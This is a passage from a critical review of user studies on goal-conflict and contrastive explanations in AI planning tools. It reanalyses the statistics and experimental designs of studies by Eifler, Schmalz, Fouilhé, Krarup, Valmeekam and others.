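The evidence from Parent's Afternoon is stronger. The researchers did not remove any returning participants in that task, and the explanation group still had higher average scores. The p-values for the difference were 0.01 after nine minutes, 0.02 after 18 and 0.04 after 30, with 39 people in one group and 38 in the other. This does not avoid the problem entirely, because the returning members of the explanation group had already passed the filter in Transport, presumably by asking questions there. But the explanation group led from the beginning, so greater persistence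 can't be the only reason.

If practice with the tool helps, the explanation group in Parent's Afternoon may even have been at a disadvantage. It had 70 members instead of 50 because Eifler and her colleagues wanted enough newcomers to compare with returning users. After the removals, 31 of the 70 were new to the tool, compared with 12 of the 50 people without explanations.

These uneven numbers suggest another departure from random assignment. In the 2021 study, once one group was full, the researchers put everyone who came later into the other group. They seem to have filled the groups unevenly in the larger study too, where Parent's Afternoon had 42 newcomers with explanations and 14 without. People who join late may differ from those who join early, for example because they take part at another time of day, but there is no obvious reason why this would favour either group.

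### Practice with the tool

After 30 minutes of Rovers, returning members of the explanation group scored better than new ones (p = 0.05 for the averages and 0.02 for the medians). Eifler and colleagues conclude that experience with the tool is a major factor in this task and may explain why the overall results showed so little benefit. In one session, a newcomer has to learn the rules of the rover's mission, how to plan by trial and revision, and what the explanations mean.

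The 2021 results suggest that much of this benefit does not come from explanations. Returning users did better than newcomers in both groups, even the one that could not ask questions. Users who had enjoyed the earlier tasks or earned a good bonus may have been more likely to choose to return, so the returning users' higher scores could reflect interest or ability instead of practice.

The relevant test of whether explanations become more useful with experience is to compare returning users who had them with returning users who did not. The gap between these two groups' scores was larger than the gap among all Rovers participants, but it was not significant at any of the three reported times (p = 0.17, 0.50 and 0.40 for the averages). With 23 people in one group and 25 in the other, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The larger gap among returning users could also be due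 to chance, since gaps between groups of this size vary a good deal. In Parent's Afternoon, new and returning members of the explanation group did not differ significantly in their scores at the three reported times.

Because people stayed in the same group throughout, returning members of the explanation group had practised asking questions in one or two earlier tasks. This is closer to how an expert would use such a tool than a single half-hour session. But keeping the same groups also means that the three tasks are not independent tests. If chance had put people who were better at planning in the explanation group at the start, their advantage would have carried over from Transport to the later tasks. The explanation group's lack of a lead in Rovers is weak evidence against this, because people who were better at planning should have done well there too.

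### How many tests, and how many studies

The main results of the 2022 paper include 18 p-values, for averages and medians at three times in three tasks. Testing at several times makes it more likely that some difference will look significant by chance, and a researcher could then choose the most favourable time. The final scores are the most natural to compare, and using them avoids that choice. The p-values for their averages were 0.01 in Transport, 0.01 in Parent's Afternoon and 0.88 in Rovers. A strict correction for testing three tasks requires a p-value below about 0.017, which the first two meet. Repeated testing therefore mainly weakens the claim that the advantage in Transport began at 15 minutes. It does not explain the advantage itself, for which the removal of participants is a more serious concern.

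The 2021 and 2022 studies also look like two stages of one study. The tasks, pay and order were the same, and both reports quote several identical remarks by participants, including the questions about the guitar and the truck's return journey. The larger study therefore very probably includes the 40 earlier participants per task. If so, the agreement between their results is not a replication. Testing a sample and then testing it again after enlarging it can also raise the risk of a false positive from 5 per cent to between 8 and 9 per cent. That increase is not enough to cast much doubt on the result for Parent's Afternoon, but the overlap would leave only one sizeable study supporting the claim that conflict explanations improve plans.

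Fouilhé and colleagues treated that claim as established when they designed their 2026 study. They gave all 131 participants some kind of conflict explanation, because they considered the comparison with no explanations already done. They also used a parent's afternoon as their task, the setting where the earlier evidence is strongest. But their version has more than twice as many conflicts as Rovers, where the advantage of explanations had faded by the end.

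## Does the form of the explanation matter?

In the studies so far, the tool answered each question by giving the conflicts as text. Some participants were unsure how to read these answers, and others wanted to see the conflicts marked on the map. In two 2026 studies, researchers kept the conflicts but changed how people got them. Schmalz and colleagues replaced the text with a chart for some participants and removed the planner for others. Fouilhé and colleagues replaced the fixed questions with a chat.

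### A chart of the conflicts

Schmalz and colleagues thought that a long list of conflicts would be tiring to read, so they made a chart with one row for each goal and three aligned parts. The right part shows each conflict as a column, with coloured circles in the rows of the goals it contains. The middle part is a grid with a cell for each pair of goals, shaded darker the more conflicts the pair shares. Bars along the top show how many conflicts each goal belongs to, from most to least. Pointing at any part of the chart highlights everything related to it.

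The example with two trucks and eleven properties shows how someone might use such a chart. If the user enforces all eleven properties, property 6 has the tallest bar because it appears in five of the ten conflicts. The darkest cell is for properties 4 and 9, which appear together in three conflicts. Suppose she gives up property 6. Property 7 then has the tallest bar in the new chart, so she gives that up too. Only the conflicts {3,8} and {2,4,9} remain, and dropping one property from each leaves her with seven, the most that any plan can satisfy.

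The chart shows how many conflicts each goal causes, but not how much she wants it. If property 6 is worth three points and the others one point each, giving up the goals with the tallest bars leaves her with seven points. Keeping property 6 and giving up 2, 5, 8 and 9 would leave her with nine. Points determine the score in these studies, so a goal that causes many conflicts may still be worth keeping.

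### Removing the planner

At an average of 25 seconds per plan, someone who tried twelve selections with the original tool would spend about five minutes waiting. Yet the tool showed participants only which goals the resulting plan satisfied, not the plan itself. Schmalz and colleagues therefore built a version that checks the stored conflicts instead of running the planner.

The printed formula for this check is wrong. It accepts a selection only if the selection is a proper subset of some conflict, so it would reject the match plus shopping, even though the parent can easily do both. The check should reject a selection only if it contains a conflict. The error is probably a misprint, because a tool that used the printed formula would have rejected many achievable selections.

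Participants who are not shown plans miss the goals that a plan would satisfy by accident. For example, if the parent enforces only the match, the planner may return a plan that also includes shopping, and she gets the points for both. In the version without plans, she learns only that the match is achievable and has to think of adding shopping herself. Schmalz and colleagues expected this to make no systematic difference, because the extra goals depend mostly on luck.

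### Three groups of thirty

There were three groups of 30 people. One used the text list with plans, as in the 2022 study, another used the chart with plans, and the third used the text list without plans. Participants watched an instruction video, had to pass a comprehension check, and practised on a small transport task. They then worked on Transport, Parent's Afternoon and Rovers, in that order, for up to 20 minutes each. Transport was a variant of the 2022 task, and the other two were unchanged. Participants received £18, plus a bonus of up to £3 per task.

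Participants did all three tasks in one sitting because returning users had done better in the 2022 study. Schmalz and colleagues wanted to know how useful each version was to people familiar with it, rather than how easy it was to learn. Participants had practised on two full tasks by the time they reached Rovers, but they were still close to beginners in Transport.

The researchers excluded a participant's results for a task if they asked fewer than two questions during it. In 2022 a similar rule applied only to the group with explanations, which could have made the groups differ. Here everyone could ask questions, so the rule is fairer. In Rovers, though, it still removed four people from the group with the text list and plans and nobody from the group without plans, perhaps because people without plans had more reason to ask.

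At every minute, Schmalz and colleagues compared the original version's scores with those of each new version. They called a difference significant only if two tests agreed, one based on averages and one on ranks. The chart and the text list did not differ significantly in any task. The only significant difference was in one task, where people with plans scored higher than people without them. This difference appeared at 12 minutes, with p-values of 0.022 and 0.025, and the p-values were no larger after that.

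It is unclear which task this was. Schmalz and colleagues name Transport in their overview of the results and again in their discussion, but name Parent's Afternoon in the sentence that gives the p-values. They suggest that participants in Transport more often chose a selection that fell short of the best one, and that the planner's extra goals then completed it. This can explain the result only if the difference was in Transport, and in that case it occurred in the task where participants had the least practice.

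The difference could also be due to chance. The researchers made two comparisons in each of three tasks. If these six comparisons were independent and no version was better than another, the probability of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be about 26 per cent, even if the researchers had looked at the scores only once. Testing at every minute raises this probability. Requiring two tests to agree lowers it only a little, because both use the same scores.

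### What the missing differences mean

Schmalz and colleagues conclude too firmly that example plans "offer no advantage" when people have conflict explanations. The one difference they found favoured plans, and with at most 30 people per group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference in the other tasks.

They also suggest that two effects may have cancelled out: people without plans got faster answers but lost the extra goals that plans achieve by accident. The study cannot separate these effects because the third version changed both things. A future tool could offer both benefits, since the computation that finds the conflicts also finds the largest achievable selections of goals. The software could immediately tell the parent that shopping fits alongside the match. Schmalz and colleagues propose studying this next.

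None of the three groups saw a plan, so the study does not test whether seeing one helps. Smith wanted the rover scientists to look at a plan and object to parts of it. The parent might accept "match and shopping" as a selection and then reject the plan because it has the children waiting in the car for an hour. In the study, participants would lose no points for that hour. Seeing a plan may therefore be more useful to people with preferences of their own than it would have been to these participants.

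The chart did slightly better in the questionnaire. People who had it rated the question "Why is 'goal X' not satisfied?" as more helpful when a plan existed (p-values of 0.019 and 0.023). They did not rate the question about why a selection was impossible significantly higher. This is odd, because answers to that question usually contain more conflicts, and a chart should help most when the list is long. Only one of several ratings differed, so chance is again a plausible explanation.

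Schmalz and colleagues offer two reasons why the chart did not improve scores. Participants may not have fully understood it, and the tasks may have been small enough for a list to work well. They also think the chart was too separate from the rest of the tool, since participants had to return to the list of goals to change their selection. They plan a version in which users click on a goal in the chart to drop it and see which conflicts disappear.

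### Six questions instead of two

*IPEXCO* (Eifler and Fouilhé, 2025) describes the platform on which Fouilhé and colleagues ran their study. The platform offers the same conflict software through two interfaces. In the template interface, the user picks from a fixed list of questions and gets a list of all the relevant conflicts or corrections. In the chat interface, she types whatever she likes and a language model handles the wording.

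Users of earlier tools could ask only two questions: why the plan lacks a goal and why no plan exists. Fouilhé and colleagues added four more after interviewing future users of a planning system at a manufacturing company. When no plan can achieve the goals a user has selected, she can also ask how to make the selection possible. When a plan exists, she can also ask whether she could add a goal, what would happen if she enforced it, and how she could achieve it.

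The "how" questions are useful because the software answers them with correction sets. In the example with eleven properties, suppose the plan satisfies properties 1, 2, 4, 5, 8, 10 and 11, and the user wants property 7. If she asks why the plan lacks it, the answer contains two sets, {5} and {8}, and she has to give up something from each. If she asks how she could get it, the answer is the single set {5,8}, and she has to give up everything in it. The second answer lists exactly what to give up, whereas with the first she has to work out the combination herself. But the two answers have to be read in opposite ways, and some participants in 2021 were already confused about whether to give up one goal or all of them.

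### How the chat produces an answer

Three of the chat's four main parts use GPT-4.1-mini, each with different instructions and examples. OpenAI released this small language model in April 2025 and has since released much stronger ones, so the study's error rates may not apply to current models.

The question suggester proposes one to three questions, which appear as buttons. It receives the enforced goals, the goals that the plan does and doesn't satisfy, and the conversation so far. The researchers added it because people in a pilot study struggled to think of questions and so asked fewer than expected, within a narrow range. An earlier paper on the system, *Conversational Goal-Conflict Explanations in Planning via Multi-Agent LLMs* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2025), describes only translators.

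The question translator identifies which of the six questions the user is asking and which goals she means. When the parent types "How can I find time to cook dinner?", it produces a "how" question about the cooking goal. The chat shows her this interpretation so that she can notice a mistake. The translator answers simple questions itself, such as what she can ask, and sends follow-up questions directly to the last part of the chat.

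The conflict engine is conventional software, with no language model. It uses the translated question to look up the relevant conflicts and correction sets, which the study's organisers had computed in advance.

The explanation translator turns this result into a reply in everyday language. It receives the user's original wording and both the conflicts and the correction sets, in case she next asks how to fix the problem. It is instructed to rely only on this information, but it can shorten a long answer or group similar conflicts. None of the four parts has access to the number of points each goal is worth, so the chat cannot recommend the best selection.

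Eifler and Fouilhé give an example of what this allows. A user asks for the conflicts in an impossible selection and receives three, two of which contain four or more goals. She asks whether one goal appears in all of them and learns from the chat that the delivery of her grandmother's groceries does. She then asks whether dropping that goal would be enough, and learns that it would. With templates, she could get the same correction by asking how to make the selection possible, but she would have to find it in a list.

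The chat can safely give one correction set and leave out the others, because each set is a complete repair. Leaving out conflicts, however, can mislead the user. If the chat showed only that property 7 conflicts with property 5, she would drop property 5 and find that property 7 is still impossible because of property 8.

Questions about several goals carry a similar risk. If the parent's plan includes only shopping and she asks whether she can add anything else, the question translator splits this into separate questions about cooking and the match. The engine answers yes to both, because each goal on its own fits alongside shopping. Unless the reply makes clear that these are separate answers, she may think she can have all three.

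The chat is also limited to the information in the engine. The 2025 paper gives "What if the truck has 20 liters more fuel?" as an example of a question people might ask. The engine in the study cannot answer it, because it stores conflicts between goals and has no information about what would happen under looser limits. According to the explanation translator's instructions, users cannot change or reschedule anything in the task.

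### Half the questions and the same scores

Participants watched a short video and spent up to ten minutes on a practice task. They then had 15 minutes to plan a day, from 8 am to 6 pm, for a parent and two children, Alice and Bob. Only the parent can drive. The 19 activities are worth one to three points each and 37 in total, but the best possible selection is worth 27. It leaves out six activities, including the parent's drink with friends, which is one of the five worth three points. People who start with the most valuable goals, a common strategy in the 2022 study, would therefore include a goal they later have to give up to reach the best score.

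The base pay was £4.20, with a bonus of up to £5 for a high score. Chance decided which interface each participant used.

| | Chat | Templates |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 66 | 65 |
| Average best score | 20.8 | 20.5 |
| Participants who reached 27 points | 10 | 9 |
| Average time in minutes | 13.9 | 14.0 |
| Average number of questions | 11.4 | 22.8 |

The scores for the templates and the chat are almost the same. If the spreads that Fouilhé and colleagues report (4.3 and 4.4 points) are standard deviations, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 1.2 points in favour of templates to 1.8 points in favour of the chat. Either interface could be slightly better, but a large advantage is unlikely in this task.

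Fouilhé and colleagues nevertheless write that their study "provides evidence of better performance" with the chat. They point to a graph in which the chat group has higher scores after the same number of selections, especially early on. That difference was not statistically significant, and it disappeared when they plotted scores against time. They suggest that chat users needed fewer selections but spent longer on each one. Needing fewer selections could help when the planner takes a long time to produce each plan, but the study does not establish that chat users need fewer.

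The difference in the number of questions is clearer, but the chat group did not necessarily receive less information, because one typed question can lead to several queries to the conflict engine. The chat group's 11.4 questions corresponded to an average of 41.7 queries, nearly twice the template group's 22.8 questions. Many of these queries came from a suggested question that participants often clicked, which asked whether they could enforce any other goals while keeping the current ones. The engine checks every remaining goal to answer it. The chat made it easier to get information, but people who got more information did not find better selections.

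Participants gave the chat higher average ratings on every item, and significantly higher ones on how much the explanations helped them improve their plans and how much they made the task easier. As with Rovers in the 2022 study, favourable opinions did not come with better scores. People may have enjoyed typing their own questions or found the replies easier to read. Either would be a good reason to offer a chat, even if it doesn't improve their plans.

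### How often the chat was right

Participants in the chat group asked 1,679 questions, 61.7 per cent of them by clicking a suggestion. That total is more than twice what 66 people asking 11.4 questions each would produce, so it probably includes the practice task. Fouilhé and colleagues checked 100 randomly chosen questions and found that the question translator had identified both the question and the goals correctly in 91. In most of the errors, the translator asked for an unnecessary clarification or treated a new question as a follow-up, so the chat replied without consulting the conflict engine.

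Accuracy may be lower for questions that people typed themselves. A suggested question should be easy to translate, since the suggester is instructed to propose questions that the engine can answer. If 62 of the 100 questions were suggestions and the translator got all of those right, it got 29 of the 38 typed questions right, or 76 per cent.

The check also covered only the first half of the process. Fouilhé and colleagues did not measure whether the replies were correct, because they considered summarised explanations difficult to judge. The 91 per cent therefore does not measure how often participants received a true and complete answer. The ratings don't show this either, since a reply that omits a conflict may read just as well as one that includes it.

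About half of the conversations ended after one question and one reply. Fouilhé and colleagues infer that in the other half, people found a single explanation insufficient. But the language model was instructed to engage the user in conversation and suggest follow-up questions. Some people may have continued because the model encouraged them to, and others because it had misunderstood them.

### Do people who ask more plan better?

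In the chat group, people who asked more questions tended to score higher. The correlation was 0.33 (p = 0.007), so the number of questions statistically accounts for about 11 per cent of the variation in scores. In the template group, the correlation was −0.16 and not significant (p = 0.20). Fouilhé and colleagues take the contrast as a sign that the chat benefits the people who use it most.

Participants were randomly assigned to an interface, but they chose how many questions to ask. As in the 2021 study, keener participants may have both asked more and planned better. Scoring well could also have led people to ask more, since a participant whose selections keep working has a reason to ask what else she can add, while one who is lost may give up asking. In both cases the correlation between questions and scores would appear even if the answers were useless.

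People who try more selections also have more chances to ask questions. Fouilhé and colleagues adjusted for this by dividing the number of questions by the number of selections, and the correlation fell to 0.25 (p = 0.04). This adjustment does not control for differences in interest or ability.

The contrast between the two groups is weaker than it looks. In the template interface, a participant who is stuck can click through one missing goal after another, so a high count may be a sign of trouble. The counts in that group also varied widely, so a few very active people can strongly affect an ordinary correlation. The rank correlation, which reduces this effect, was 0.32 with the chat and zero with templates. A direct test of the difference between the groups gives a p-value of about 0.005 for the ordinary correlations but about 0.07 for the rank correlations.

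Such a correlation does not seem to require a chat. The correlations with fixed questions in the 2021 study were about as large, though not significant in such small groups.

To find out whether asking more questions leads to better plans, researchers would have to randomly assign how many questions each participant can ask, for instance five or twenty. They could also show the suggestions to only half of the chat users. The comparison between the interfaces comes closest to such an experiment. In it, the group that got far more answers from the conflict engine did not score significantly higher.

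### What both studies leave out

Everyone in both studies received conflict explanations, so the results cannot show that explanations are better than none. The groups would have similar scores whether every form of explanation improved people's selections by the same amount or no form helped.

The 2022 participants without explanations cannot serve as the missing group. Schmalz and colleagues reused two of the tasks, but their participants had passed a comprehension check, earned more than three times the base pay and worked through the tasks in a single session with shorter time limits. Any of these differences could change the scores. Fouilhé and colleagues kept the setting of a parent's afternoon but wrote a new version of the task, with more goals and far more conflicts, so their scores cannot be compared with the earlier ones either.

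The researchers also disabled the chat's goal translator, the feature most relevant to objective refinement, so that all participants would work on the same problem and their scores would be comparable. In the full platform, the translator turns a typed wish such as "never bring kids shopping" into a goal that the planner can use. With it, the parent who only wanted everyone to eat together could replace the cooking goal instead of keeping or dropping it. A chat may be most useful to people who are still working out what to ask for, and none of these participants had to do that.

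## Explaining a plan by comparing it with the one the user expected

The parent can learn from a goal-conflict explanation that cooking dinner means cancelling the match, but not what the afternoon would then look like. Some systems therefore answer her question with a second plan. She names something she expected, such as dinner in the oven by five. The planner looks for a plan that includes it, and she compares that plan with the original.

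Researchers call a question of the form "why this rather than that?" a contrastive question. The "that" is the foil, the action or plan the user expected. Studies of how people respond to such comparisons have mostly measured how satisfied people were or whether they accepted the plan. None of the studies described below measured whether people changed their goals.

### From a question to a second plan

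Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) describe the method in detail in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*. Their software turns the foil (the alternative the user expected) into a constraint, adds it to the planning task, and runs the same planner again. It then shows the new plan beside the original.

The example is a small warehouse with six shelves in a ring and two robots, Tom and Jerry. Pallet 1 has to go from shelf 3 to shelf 6, and pallet 2 from shelf 6 to shelf 1. A robot must prepare each destination shelf before a pallet can go on it, and it can't do so while carrying a pallet. The robots can't be at the same shelf at the same time. The cost of a plan is the time it takes.

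In the planner's solution, Tom prepares both shelves and moves out of the way, while Jerry does all the carrying. Jerry brings pallet 1 to shelf 6, picks up pallet 2 there and takes it to shelf 1. The plan takes 20.003 time units, the shortest time possible. A user may find it odd that Tom visits shelf 6 early on, where pallet 2 is, and leaves without it, so she may ask why Tom doesn't load pallet 2.

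To answer, the software adds a fact that becomes true only when Tom loads pallet 2 at shelf 6, and makes this fact one of the goals. The planner then finds a plan that takes 23.502 units, so the user's suggestion adds 3.499 units.

The timetable shows why. Tom has to prepare shelf 1 before he can put anything on it, so he goes there, comes back for the pallet and makes the trip again. Jerry reaches shelf 5 with pallet 1 at time 8 but has to wait 11 units because Tom needs shelf 6. The software colours the actions that are new, missing or rescheduled and displays both costs, but the user has to work out what caused the extra trip and the wait.

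Every plan that satisfies the constraint added by a user's question is also a plan for the original task, so the best constrained plan can never be better than the best original one. But planners often run out of time before they find the best plan, and then the added constraint can lead to a better plan. When Krarup and colleagues tested the method with randomly generated questions, one constraint on a crate-stacking task reduced the length of the plan from 256 to about 171. A question can therefore reveal a weakness in the planner as well as a mistake by the user.

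The same property limits what a user can ask for, because she can add demands but can't withdraw any. Suppose the match is a hard goal and the parent asks why the plan doesn't include dinner. The restricted task has no solution, and the software reports only that it found no plan. A goal conflict would have shown her that the match was the obstacle. She also can't tell whether dinner is impossible or the planner needed more time. In the tests with random questions, the planner found no plan within the time limit for 86 of 840 restricted tasks, and none of these was provably impossible.

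A user who likes the second plan can keep it and ask about it in turn, building up a series of constraints. She may end up with the first plan, the last, one in between or none. This is a form of iterative planning, and the constraints may express preferences that the planner didn't have. But an earlier version of the paper notes that the constraints do not generalise to other starting situations or goals. If the user wants the robots to share the work, "Tom loads pallet 2" corrects one plan but doesn't state that objective, so it will not produce the same result with tomorrow's pallets.

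### What people ask about plans

Krarup and colleagues found out what people ask about plans before choosing the types of question their software could answer. They paid 15 people with no background in planning to watch three animated plans: a family crossing a river, trucks and aeroplanes delivering packages, and a robot arranging objects on a grid. Participants wrote down questions until they could think of no more, producing 168 in total.

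| What participants asked about | Questions |
|---|---|
| Why the plan includes an action | 75 |
| Why it uses one action instead of another | 35 |
| Why it leaves out an action | 17 |
| Why an action happens at a certain time | 14 |
| Why actions happen in a certain order | 10 |
| Anything else | 17 |

Of the 168 questions, 157 began with "why". The instructions for the second and third animations limited participants to questions about decisions in the plan, which favours "why" questions. The first animation had no such limit, but 65 of the 67 questions about it were also "why" questions.

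Krarup and colleagues conclude that about 90 per cent of the questions were contrastive, but this figure depends on how they classified them. They counted "why does the plan include this action?" as contrastive even if the participant had mentioned no alternative, because they took it to mean "rather than leave it out". Only the 35 questions in the second row clearly name another action that the participant expected.

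The difference affects what counts as a good answer. Someone who asks why Tom prepares shelf 6 may only want to know what the preparation is for. The software would instead forbid the action and show what happens without it. If the action is essential, no plan works without it, so there is nothing to show. In the tests with random questions, the planner failed most often on this type, finding no plan for 30 of 120 questions. This was also the most common type of question in the study.

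All these questions are about actions and their timing, not goals. The goal-conflict tools instead explained why a plan leaves out something the user wanted. That question arises only when the planner can leave goals out.

### Coloured differences

In a second study, Krarup and colleagues randomly split 20 volunteers into two groups of ten. Everyone tried to understand the warehouse plan, could ask as many questions as they liked, and saw the resulting plan next to the original. For one group, the software also coloured the differences and highlighted the costs. People in this group asked 5.1 questions on average, compared with 3.7 in the other.

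Participants then rated statements about their satisfaction with the explanations on a five-point scale. The median rating was 4 with the highlighting and 3 without. The reported p-value is about 0.0000001, which is surprisingly small for 20 people. That value matches a test that treats about 160 ratings, or eight per person, as independent. Ratings by the same person tend to agree, so such a test makes the evidence look stronger than it is. With 20 independent observations, the same test statistic would give a p-value of about 0.00003. That is still small, but this calculation can't replace an analysis of each person's average rating.

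The study shows that people prefer a comparison with the differences marked. Both groups could ask contrastive questions, so it doesn't show that contrastive explanations help. It also can't show whether anyone's objectives changed, because the task was to understand a given plan, and Krarup and colleagues say they did not track how participants' own ideas of the problem developed. Some participants wanted more than a comparison, such as the rules behind the plan or the reason for choosing a particular action.

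### Reading preferences from the foil

The warehouse software tests the user's suggestion and reports the result. *RADAR-X* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2022) also treats the suggestion as evidence of what the user wants. Its system helps a fire chief plan the response to a small fire in Tempe, Arizona. It suggests that the chief send small fire engines and address the media. The chief expected to send both small and big engines, post on social media and address the media.

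This foil is impossible for two reasons in the planner's description of the task. The chief can't send both kinds of engine, and he can't address the media after posting on social media because journalists will already have the news from the post. He doesn't know either fact. The system is assumed to start with an accurate model of his beliefs about the task, and it searches for the smallest correction to them that rules out his foil.

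Here the explanation covers the social media post but not the engines. One correction is enough to show that the four actions don't fit together, but not to repair the request. If the user gives up addressing the media and tries again, the request will still fail because of the engines.

RADAR-X therefore also suggests new plans, using one of three strategies. The closest-plan strategy keeps as many actions from the foil as possible. For each action in the foil, the planner must either carry it out or discard it and incur a high penalty. In the example, the resulting plan keeps two actions from the foil, the small engines and the media address. Both were already in the original plan, so the chief gets neither of the additions he asked for. Any combination of one engine type and one way of informing the public would also have kept two actions, and counting actions can't show which combination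 he prefers.

With the conflict-sets strategy, the chief sees each minimal group of incompatible actions and chooses one action to remove from each. He makes two choices, one about engines and one about publicity, and the planner builds a plan around the remaining actions.

With the plausible-sets strategy, he instead sees every workable combination of his actions to which no more of them can be added, and picks one. Here there are four. The list can grow quickly, since ten separate pairs of incompatible actions would produce 1,024 combinations, though he could settle them one pair at a time with ten choices. When there are only a few combinations, choosing between them may be easier than settling one clash at a time.

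All three strategies assume that the user wants the actions in the foil. But the chief may have wanted to address the media only because he thought journalists would otherwise miss the news. Once he learns that they will see the post, he may no longer care about the address. A foil can reflect a preference, a mistaken belief or both, so a system that preserves as much of it as possible may keep actions that the user wanted only because of a mistaken belief.

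No user study of the three strategies has been reported. Valmeekam and colleagues instead studied what people ask when a system suggests an unexpected plan. They gave 35 students a simple delivery task, had them choose a plan, and then suggested a different one. The students had incomplete information about the task, so the suggested plan looked invalid to them. Thirty-two asked for an explanation. Given two questions to choose from, 20 asked why the system had suggested its plan and 12 asked why it had not suggested theirs.

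Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that a substantial minority of people want contrastive explanations. However, the students didn't have to think of a plan for comparison, because the software used the one they had already chosen. The study therefore doesn't show how often people would construct such a plan themselves, or whether it would reflect their preferences.

Two missing facts explained the disagreement. Students who asked about the system's plan learned both at once, while those who asked about their own plan learned one and could then request the other. Among students who received the facts one at a time, 83 per cent accepted the system's plan, compared with 42 per cent of those who received them together. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that too much information at once may be hard to understand. But the students chose which question to ask, so the groups may have differed from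 the start. The figures are also inconsistent, since no whole number of people is 42 per cent of 20.

To accept the system's plan, the students had to correct a false belief about the task. Their goal did not change, so the study measures understanding and acceptance, not whether people refine their objectives.

RADAR, the system's predecessor, also explained its plans but did not let users specify an alternative. Valmeekam and colleagues cite two earlier papers by Grover and colleagues, on RADAR and on a related system called iPass, as evidence that such systems help people make faster and better decisions. They credit these benefits to the systems as a whole. The benefits are not evidence that the explanations helped, because a planning aid that checks and completes plans could produce them without explaining anything.

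### A week of household electricity

Liu, McAreavey and Liu (2024), in *A User Study on Contrastive Explanations for Multi-Effector Temporal Planning*, compared contrastive explanations with no explanation. Their program, Cuttlefish, schedules a home's washing machine, dryer, dishwasher, electric car and battery for a week. Electricity prices change every hour, and the program looks for the cheapest schedule that meets the household's requirements.

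Participants looked at schedules for two fictional people. Alice works during the day and Bob works nights, so Bob's schedule has tighter limits. One group only saw the recommended schedules. The other could also select an appliance, enter a different time, and see a new schedule with a message stating how much the bill would rise. Liu, McAreavey and Liu assigned people to the groups at random and analysed the answers of 63 people with explanations and 65 without. They report these average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7:

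| Statement about the schedule | Person | With explanations | Without | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to understand | Alice | 5.58 | 5.22 | 0.055 |
| | Bob | 5.33 | 5.08 | 0.169 |
| Satisfied with it | Alice | 5.72 | 5.34 | 0.033 |
| | Bob | 5.63 | 5.02 | 0.010 |
| Useful for this person | Alice | 5.94 | 5.57 | 0.029 |
| | Bob | 5.58 | 5.20 | 0.076 |

Satisfaction was significantly higher for both schedules, but usefulness was significantly higher only for Alice's. Neither difference in understanding was significant, although the paper concludes that the explanations can improve people's ratings of their understanding.

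The p-values come from one-sided tests, which count only differences in favour of explanations. Two-sided tests would double them, leaving only the p-value for Bob's satisfaction rating below 0.05. Even that one would not meet the threshold of about 0.008 set by a strict correction for six comparisons. All six differences favour the explanation group, which makes it less likely that there was no effect. But the same people gave all six ratings, so the differences are not independent evidence.

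People with explanations also had to ask at least five questions about each schedule, and they spent a median of 55 minutes on the study, compared with 15 for the others. They spent much of the extra time waiting, because the planner took about two minutes to answer a new question. Higher ratings could come from the explanations, from studying the schedules for longer, or from putting more effort into them.

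Written comments suggest one benefit of the explanations. People who received them seem to have stopped suspecting that a cheaper schedule existed once they had tried a few alternatives and seen the bill rise. People without explanations wrote 13 comments questioning whether individual tasks in Bob's schedule were at sensible times. People with explanations wrote only three comments about the timing of his tasks, and most of their comments on timing were about the order of washing and drying.

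The program could also give a misleading comparison. Alice needs one wash a week, outside the hours of 11 pm to 7 am. If a participant asks why the machine doesn't run at midnight instead, the program adds a midnight wash to Alice's requirements but can't remove the original one, so the new schedule contains two washes and the bill includes both. Some participants noticed such unwanted extra tasks. The warehouse method also could only add requirements, not replace them.

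Participants also objected that the dryer should run after the washing machine. Cuttlefish had no such rule, and participants could ask only for particular times, not for an order. Seeing the schedule had made them notice a missing requirement, which is how objective refinement should start, but they had no way to enter it into the program. Liu, McAreavey and Liu suggest that a user might adopt the requirements behind an alternative schedule as her own. Their study didn't measure this, and participants judged schedules for people whose requirements the study had fixed.

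### Why the other plan is worse

Telling a user that her alternative adds 40 pence to the bill doesn't explain why it is more expensive. A planner may also not choose an alternative for reasons other than price. Brandão, Canal and colleagues (2021), in *Towards providing explanations for robot motion planning*, distinguish several reasons why a robot might not move as the user expected: the expected movement may be worse by the planner's criterion, it may be impossible, or the planner may not have found it in time. In one example, a robot takes an unexpected route around a table, and the explanation is that the planner stopped after ten seconds but would have found the expected route within 30.

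In one study, 29 experienced roboticists saw four prepared explanations and gave each a median satisfaction rating of 6 out of 7. There was no comparison group, and the roboticists were not given a plan to improve. The study shows that experts liked the examples, but not that explanations affected what anyone asked a robot to do.

In *How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans*, Krarup, Coles and colleagues (2026) studied what kind of reason people themselves give. Twenty participants read about four planning tasks and saw the best plan for each. They then explained in writing why adding a constraint made the plan longer or the task impossible. Each participant answered two questions per task, giving 160 explanations in total.

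In one task, a driver delivers cereals to a grocer and meat to a butcher. The drive takes 10 minutes from the depot to the grocer, 15 from the grocer to the butcher, and 20 from the depot to the butcher. Meat spoils after 21 minutes without refrigeration. A refrigerated truck can visit the grocer first, which takes 25 minutes of driving, but an unrefrigerated truck has to visit the butcher first, which takes 35. Participants had to explain the difference.

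Krarup, Coles and colleagues check an explanation by removing the fact it mentions from the task and planning again. If meat never spoiled, both trucks would take the 25-minute route. Spoilage therefore accounts for the whole difference. They call such a simplification of the task an abstraction, and measure its effects with two formulas:

Convergence = 1 − (difference in cost after the simplification ÷ difference before it)

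Perturbation = change in the cost of the original plan ÷ cost of the original plan

If we count only driving time, removing spoilage gives a convergence of 1 − 0/10 = 1 and a perturbation of 0/25 = 0. If we instead ignored the drive between the grocer and the butcher, both trucks could finish in ten minutes, so convergence would still be 1, but perturbation would be 15/25 = 0.6. Spoilage is the better explanation because removing it eliminates the difference without changing the plan the user asked about.

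Of the 160 explanations, 123 gave a cause and 37 only described how the plans differed. Krarup, Coles and colleagues could match 151 of the explanations to at least one abstraction. The explanations contained 265 abstractions, of which 159 removed the whole difference between the plans, and 127 of those also left the cost of the original plan unchanged.

The evidence that people explain with abstractions is weaker than the 94 per cent figure suggests. Almost any statement of a relevant fact about the task will match some abstraction, even a mere description such as "the extra trip adds five minutes". Krarup, Coles and colleagues compare their percentages with a chance level of 50 per cent, but nobody knows what share would match if people were not reasoning with abstractions. The more informative result is that people usually mentioned causes, even though the instructions allowed them to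 mention only the longer route.

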